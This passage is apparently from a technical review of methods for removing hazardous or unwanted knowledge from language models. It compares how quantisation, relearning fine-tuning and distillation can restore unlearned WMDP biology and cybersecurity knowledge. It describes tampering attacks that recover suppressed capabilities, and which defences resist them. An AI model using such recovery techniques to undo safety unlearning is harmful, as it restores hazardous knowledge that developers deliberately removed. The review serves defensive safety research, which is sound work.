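The basic version of quantisation rounds the unlearned weights by a fixed rule, without using any text, further training or copy of the original model. Whatever the rounded model knows about the novels was therefore already in the unlearned weights. In a relearning test, by contrast, the fine-tuning data might have taught the model the text.

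Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the small size of the weight changes. With N bits, a simple rounding rule is

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

If the largest weight in a group is 200, the step Δ is 25 for 4 bits and about 1.56 for 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 5 to 8. With 4 bits, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 4.7 and 7.8, so the change survives. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to protect a model's other abilities. The benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues reviewed use learning rates at least ten times smaller than those in ordinary training. *QUAIL* (2026) similarly explains that rounding is likely to erase changes smaller than half a step.

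Some small changes do cross a rounding boundary. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries and the step is 25, a change of 3 moves 12% of them across one. Each of those weights jumps by 25, so the average change across all weights is still 3. The effect of unlearning may therefore survive rounding even when most weights round to their old values.

Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation by making larger changes to the parts of the model that most affected the forget loss. When they modified the first gradient-ascent method this way, the model scored 16.6 before rounding and 16.4 after it, which supports their explanation. The larger changes could also badly damage the model. When they modified the gradient-ascent method that trains on the retain set, a measure of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 and a measure of factual knowledge from 6.7 to 0. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning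 via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes training a small set of added weights instead. If an unlearning method passes the rounding test, its changes are large enough to survive rounding, but the knowledge may still be in the model.

### Clamping features

If fine-tuning tends to leave stored knowledge in place, an alternative is to find that knowledge and edit it directly. One way to look for it is with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and many respond to a recognisable subject.

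In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this on two small Gemma models, using the WMDP biology questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For the older model, this left 172 of the 1,273 questions.

As internal evidence, the researchers pointed to features that responded strongly to biology texts and rarely to ordinary ones. One feature responded to texts about evolution and natural selection. When the researchers set it to zero on a relevant question, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. The answer changed only when they forced the feature to a negative value whenever it was active. At around −20, the model chose a wrong option with similar confidence. The feature's highest natural value on biology text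 was about 11, so the intervention pushed in the opposite direction, and by more than the feature normally contributed.

The feature showed where the activations carried information about the topic, but the model did not need that feature to answer. Farrell and colleagues then tested whether the direction of the negative push mattered. They still used the biology features to decide when to intervene, but pushed along randomly chosen features instead. In the newer Gemma model, this removed much less knowledge than the original intervention and did more damage to ordinary text. In the older one, it worked just as well as the original. This suggests that the biology features had served mainly to detect the topic there, and that the intervention worked much like RMU, which adds a disruptive vector when the text is hazardous.

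The method Farrell and colleagues use alters activations while the model runs, and they acknowledge that the original knowledge remains in the weights. They report no relearning test, but none is necessary to support this claim.

### Finding the layers that look up a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of choosing which weights to edit. Output tracing alters components one at a time and selects those that most affect the final answer. Fact-lookup localisation looks for the feed-forward sublayers that add a fact to the residual stream, before later components extract it and turn it into an answer.

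One dataset contained 1,567 athletes and their sports. The researchers trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. They selected the layers where accuracy rose sharply, which suggests that those layers add the sport to the athlete's representation. The answers in a second dataset were too varied for probes, so the researchers first found the components that write the answer to the output, and then the feed-forward sublayers that supply those components. They fine-tuned only the selected weights to replace the true answers with false ones.

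Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, editing the components identified by output tracing was often no better than editing the whole model. Editing the lookup layers was more robust. The false answer carried over better to multiple-choice questions, and probes of the activations found it more often. When the researchers retrained each model on the true answers for half of the edited facts, the true answers for the other half returned more slowly than with other edits, or not at all.

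The comparison controlled for the size of the edit by having output tracing, fact lookup and a random choice of components all cover the same number of weights. A further control trained randomly chosen feed-forward sublayers. The location of the edit therefore seems to matter. Guo and colleagues suggest that output tracing tends to select the extraction components, which many facts share. Editing those components can block one route to the answer but leave the fact accessible through other routes.

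The relearning test suited some edits better than others. When the researchers edited randomly chosen athletes from three sports, retraining the model on the true sports of one half gave it little help with the other half. In another task, they edited all the players of a single sport, so retraining on half of them reveals the answer for the rest, and a model could score well without having kept any of the edited knowledge. Recovery in that task would therefore be weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, though resistance to relearning is more impressive there.

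A probe alone can't show where a model stores a fact. Its accuracy may rise at a layer because that layer adds the sport, or because the layer converts existing information into a form the probe can read. The better relearning results make the first explanation more likely, but they don't show that the edited layers contained the only copy of the fact, or that training the model to give a false answer had removed the true one.

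### Editing value vectors

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method that edits the value vectors Hong and colleagues had found intact after ordinary unlearning. PISCES takes sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of feed-forward sublayers and applies them to the value vectors, which is reasonable because those outputs are weighted sums of value vectors. To find the features of a concept such as Harry Potter, it passes each feature's direction through the model's output layer and looks for features that mostly raise or lower the scores of tokens related to the concept. The researchers check the selection by hand. PISCES then finds the value vectors in which these features are strong, gives the features negative values, and writes the altered vectors back into the model.

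This evidence reflects what the model stores more directly than a probe's does, because it comes from the weights. It shows what a value vector would contribute to the output if the model used that vector. It doesn't cover concepts for which the autoencoder has no clear feature, and it is less reliable in early layers, because later layers must process their contributions before they affect the output.

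The relearning test fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept, excluding passages that contained answers to the test questions. The table gives accuracy on open questions as a percentage of the original model's, averaged over 11 concepts.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, before and after relearning | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3% → 51.5% | 7.7% → 65.4% |
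| RMU | 21.8% → 79.4% | 8.3% → 93.2% |
| ELM, which trains a small set of added weights | 15.0% → 85.4% | 21.2% → 103.1% |
| MEMIT, which edits individual facts | 16.1% → 52.1% | 24.5% → 100.8% |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU were almost equally effective before relearning, but afterward RMU had lost nearly all of its effect, while PISCES kept about a third. On Gemma, MEMIT matched PISCES after relearning, but it also reduced accuracy on similar subjects to 38% of the original, compared with 84.1% for PISCES. General damage may therefore account for some of MEMIT's resistance to relearning.

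More than half of the original accuracy still returned after PISCES. Some of this may be new learning, because there was no comparison with a model that lacked the concept. The edit is also hard to call a deletion, because the negative values make an edited value vector suppress the concept's tokens. A later paper by some of the same researchers describes PISCES as a method for suppressing output in free text, and leaves it out of the main comparison because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions.

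### Knowledge in the token embeddings

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) argues that edits to feed-forward sublayers miss another store of knowledge, the embedding table, which turns each token into a vector before the first layer. The embeddings of "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand", for example, may share a component related to Harry Potter.

Their method, EMBER, approximates each embedding as a sum of shared features, each of which can appear in at most 1% of the tokens. It selects features concentrated in tokens from text about the concept, uses a language model to check them, and subtracts them from those tokens' embeddings. The edits affect at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with three methods that change feed-forward sublayers. One of them, CRISP, trains a model to suppress the sparse-autoencoder features that text about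 the concept activates.

These are the average scores on four-option questions about 18 concepts for Llama 3.1 8B. The original model scored 84.4%.

| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |

Adding EMBER to RMU hardly changed the score after erasure but lowered the score after relearning by 23 points. An output test alone would not have shown this difference. With the best combination, EMBER plus direct edits to feed-forward weights, the model scored 29.1% before relearning and 35% after, only about ten points above chance. On the smaller Gemma model, EMBER lowered the score after relearning from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

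The direction of the edit also mattered. On Llama, EMBER alone reduced accuracy to 45.8%. Adding random noise of matching size to the same embeddings left it at 76.9%, and replacing them with the average embedding left it at 69.6%.

Suslik and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the embeddings contain knowledge of the concept. But later layers also use the embeddings to look up facts. If an edit makes "Hogwarts" harder to recognise, value vectors that contain facts about the school may stay intact but no longer be activated. Relearning could then be difficult because the model has to rebuild the signal that activates them, even though most of the facts remain in later layers. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

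For Gemma, the claim that EMBER removes knowledge from the weights is partly false because of how the edit is designed. The original model uses one embedding table both to read and to produce tokens. EMBER edits only the input side, because even small changes to the output side badly degraded the model's text. The edited model's output layer therefore still contains an unedited copy of the embeddings that EMBER changed. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew this could reverse the edit, although their relearning test showed no sign of the copy.

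## Removals that resisted recovery

EMBER, in its best combination, largely withstood researchers' attempts to fine-tune the knowledge back, as have several other methods. The information may no longer be in the weights, or the method may have made the network hard to train, so that knowledge it still contains takes longer to return.

### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied relearning in image classifiers small enough to retrain. In one experiment, they tried to make a network forget 500 of the airplane photographs in CIFAR-10. They chose atypical airplanes because a network retrained without the typical ones still recognises them.

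After unlearning with several existing methods, accuracy on the forgotten photographs was about 50%, close to that of a retrained network. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks only on the retain set, which excludes the forgotten photographs. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% for some unlearned networks but stayed at about 50% for the retrained network. Additional training on airplanes can't explain the difference, because the retrained network received the same training.

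To find out why some methods held up better, they measured how far unlearning had moved the weights from their original values θ₀ to the new values θ_u:

‖θ_u − θ₀‖ = √(Σ_i (θ_u,i − θ₀,i)²).

In general, the further the weights had moved, the less the network recovered. The researchers also tested networks along the straight line between the two sets of weights,

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ_u, with t between 0 and 1.

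Performance breaks down partway along the line between the original and the retrained network. It does not break down between the original network and one treated with SCRUB, a method that pushes a network's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. SCRUB was among the easiest methods to reverse.

This suggests why distance matters. The original weights fit the retain set well, so fine-tuning on that set can easily lead back to them if they are close by and no barrier stands in the way. From further away, fine-tuning is more likely to reach other weights that fit the retain set but not the forgotten photographs.

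Siddiqui and colleagues used this idea to design new methods. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Another fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. A third method, which creates a barrier halfway along the line, produced a larger barrier than the others but moved the weights relatively little. It was less resistant, so distance predicted resistance better than barrier size did.

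The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images. The relearning runs used to compare them lasted only 10 passes through the data, compared with 100 for unlearning.

Distance from the original weights alone can't show that information is gone. If we swap two hidden neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function and contains the same information. But its weights may be far from the original ones, and performance may break down along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

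### Changing the minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* looks for a similar explanation in the activations. The researchers applied principal component analysis to activations in the feed-forward sublayers of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. For each component v_k, they measured how much of the change made by unlearning was undone by relearning:

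R_k = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩.

Here h_o is the activation in the original model, h_u the activation after unlearning and h_r the activation after relearning. The ratio is 1 if relearning fully reversed the change and 0 if it reversed none of it. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes to minor components were much more likely to last.

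The paper explains this with an approximate formula,

R_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T),

where σ_k² is the variance along the component, T the number of relearning steps and c a constant. Many texts share the dominant components, so different fine-tuning examples push the model in similar directions there. Minor components vary from text to text, and the pushes largely cancel out. According to the formula, a component with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. The derivation assumes that activations change roughly linearly with the weights, which is most plausible for small changes.

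The proposed method, minor component unlearning (MCU), projects the average activation and the dominant components out of the activations before computing the unlearning loss. This steers unlearning towards the minor components. The researchers combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of feed-forward sublayers away from their original directions. They also tested it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the weight updates.

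They used the independent-facts test, retraining on the facts in T for 100 epochs with WMDP and 30 with Years. The table shows accuracy on the held-out facts in V after retraining, where guessing would give 25%.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning or retraining | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
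| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

CIR accounts for most of the resistance. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking alone lowered the scores by less than four points, while adding it to CIR lowered them by three to nine. MCU wasn't always the best addition. On cybersecurity, combining CIR with SAM, which is meant to make the unlearned state less sensitive to small weight changes, gave 28.5%. The full combination also worked on Qwen3 8B, which scored 36.4%, 26.1% and 30.9% on the three tests.

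The WMDP subsets contain only 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, and only a fifth of each is used for testing. With about 41 and 29 test questions, the 3.3-point difference in biology may be noise. A control experiment supports the theory better. Cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was 31.6% when the researchers projected out the dominant directions, 36.9% when they projected out middle-ranking ones, and 37.6% when they projected out random ones.

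They also ran a stronger test, training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. Accuracy on V reached only 28.7% in cybersecurity and 28.0% in biology with the full combination, compared with 35.8% and 31.8% without MCU.

The formula predicts slow recovery, not permanent removal. The paper adds that fine-tuning on related text may never reliably restore the minor components, because the signal along them averages out. But a model might regain an answer without regaining its original activations. Even if it never regained the answer, the fact could still be stored in weights that no longer receive the right input.

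### Distilling into a fresh network

Erasure by distillation was the hardest to reverse in Kodama and colleagues' two-layer networks. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested distillation in language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025).

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students ended up with almost the same outputs as their teacher.

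The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started as the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two. The student with random starting weights learned at about the same speed as the English-only model. An experiment in which the models had to forget multiplication and division gave the same pattern.

A model can therefore match a reference model's outputs almost perfectly and still keep something that helps it relearn.

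We can use the definition from Deeb and Roger to see why random starting weights help. Let Y be the forgotten fact, D the text used for distillation, O the teacher's outputs on that text, and θ_S the student's final weights. A student that starts from random weights can learn about Y only through O and D, so

I(θ_S; Y) ≤ I(O, D; Y).

When a model is distilled into a fresh network, the student's weights can't contain Y if neither the text nor the teacher's outputs reveal anything about it. But a low test score is far from enough to show that the outputs reveal nothing. The student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and a consistent slight preference for "1948" over "1949" could reveal the year.

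Lee and colleagues next replaced the English-only teacher with models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. Distilling these models into fresh networks made relearning much slower, and in some cases nearly as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. The result was weakest for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for a teacher trained to give maximally uncertain answers on the forget set.

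Distilling into a completely fresh network costs about as much as training a model from scratch. To reduce the cost, they developed UNDO, which randomises the unlearned weights only partly before distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN.

N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old network to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computation.

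But partial randomisation weakens the argument from information theory, because the student no longer starts from random weights. One comparison used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, which makes the starting weights 0.4θ_unlearned + 0.06N. If the trained weights are about as large as the random ones, the part kept from the unlearned model is nearly seven times as large as the noise.

The WMDP experiments used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 restores the unlearned model, so this step removes no information. Any removal has to happen during the distillation that follows, which isn't guaranteed to overwrite all the old knowledge.

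On WMDP, UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score by about five points and had no clear overall advantage over other methods. Stronger randomisation wasn't practical, since with α = 0.6 the MMLU score was still only 25% after distillation. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation run, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the number used in the model's original training. They expect developers with more computing power and the original data to do better, but they didn't test this.

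### Models that never saw the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data instead of deleting knowledge from a trained model. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to the biology questions in WMDP. A keyword list flagged documents for removal. In one version of the filter, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last part of training and restored some.

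The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

A filtered model has no suppressed knowledge to uncover, apart from what the filter missed or what the model inferred from other documents. If it learns the subject slowly, that is mostly because learning the subject from text takes that much training. It is therefore the closest researchers have to a model known to lack a body of pretraining knowledge. They could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and check whether it relearns the subject faster than the filtered model learns it.

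The filtered models could still use relevant information that someone supplied in the input, so lacking knowledge of a subject does not make a model safe in every setting. None of the defences in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

The table compares the tests and costs. The fine-tuning budgets are not equivalent, because the models and the fine-tuning data differ.

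| Method | Fine-tuning in the test | Computing cost | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the weights away | 10 epochs | Up to 100 epochs, compared with 300 for original training | Lowest test accuracy of the methods compared |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 100 epochs on WMDP, 30 on Years | About 210–230 training steps in one comparison | MMLU 65.1% → 63.8–64.7% |
| UNDO, language and arithmetic | 500 steps | 60–80% of retraining at the strongest setting | Target of 95% of the teacher's performance |
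| UNDO, WMDP | Up to 500 steps | Distillation on 300 million tokens | MMLU about 5 points lower |
| Data filtering | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Full pretraining, plus less than 1% for filtering | No loss observed |

### Gone, or only harder to relearn

Some methods are designed to slow relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes a model's weights with random ones to raise the condition number of its weight matrices, which is the ratio of the most a matrix stretches any input to the least. When this ratio is high, training tends to make fast progress in some directions and very slow progress in others.

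After enough rounds of mixing, the weights become indistinguishable from random starting weights, which contain no knowledge. Mixing can therefore both destroy information and make a network harder to train. UNDO and the noise method of Siddiqui and colleagues also disturb all the weights, so slow relearning after either could result from both lost information and harder training.

Comparing how fast the unlearned model and a model known to lack the knowledge learn it settles some cases. If the unlearned model is faster, it probably kept something useful. If it is slower, it must be harder to train, because lacking the knowledge would only make it as slow as the other model. Equal speeds are ambiguous, because surviving knowledge could speed up relearning enough to offset a general difficulty in learning.

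To resolve this, researchers could also teach both models new material that neither has seen. Write t_u and t_n for the number of steps that the unlearned model and the model without the knowledge need to reach a given score. The relative learning time is then

(t_u / t_n on the forgotten subject) / (t_u / t_n on the new subject).

Suppose both models need 1,000 steps on the forgotten subject. If both also need 800 steps on the new subject, the ratio is 1, as we would expect after removal. But if the unlearned model needs 1,600 steps on the new subject, the ratio is 0.5. The unlearned model then learns new material at half the normal speed but relearns the forgotten subject as fast as a normal model learns it, so some of the old knowledge has probably survived.

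The experiment with two students comes closest to this test. Both went through the same distillation, so if distillation made networks hard to train, the student that started as the bilingual model should also have been slow to relearn the second language. The other student learned it about as fast as the English-only model, which nobody had tried to make resistant. This is good evidence that distillation into a fresh network does not carry over the removed knowledge. Teaching the models a third language would test the remaining alternative, that the student that started as the bilingual model had trained for longer and so learned anything faster.

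The evidence for MCU is less clear. None of its five reported measures shows how well the unlearned models learned the facts in T. If they learned those facts poorly, low accuracy on V may only mean that the retraining didn't work well.

Resistance to a short fine-tuning run is also weak evidence of resistance to a longer one. If relearning reverses 5% of the change along a minor component in 100 steps, the formula for R_k predicts that it will reverse 99.4% in 10,000.

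Whether a removal resists recovery can depend as much on the type of test as on its length. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method meant to make safeguards withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR to unlearned image classifiers, it added no resistance, even to short relearning runs. Lee and colleagues point out that some attacks in TAR's own evaluation had fully restored the model's performance.

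Longer tests that train on text about the forgotten subject need to include a comparison with a model that lacks the knowledge at every training budget, because even that model will eventually learn the subject. Researchers can extend the independent-facts test well beyond 100 epochs because its training data doesn't contain the answers to V.
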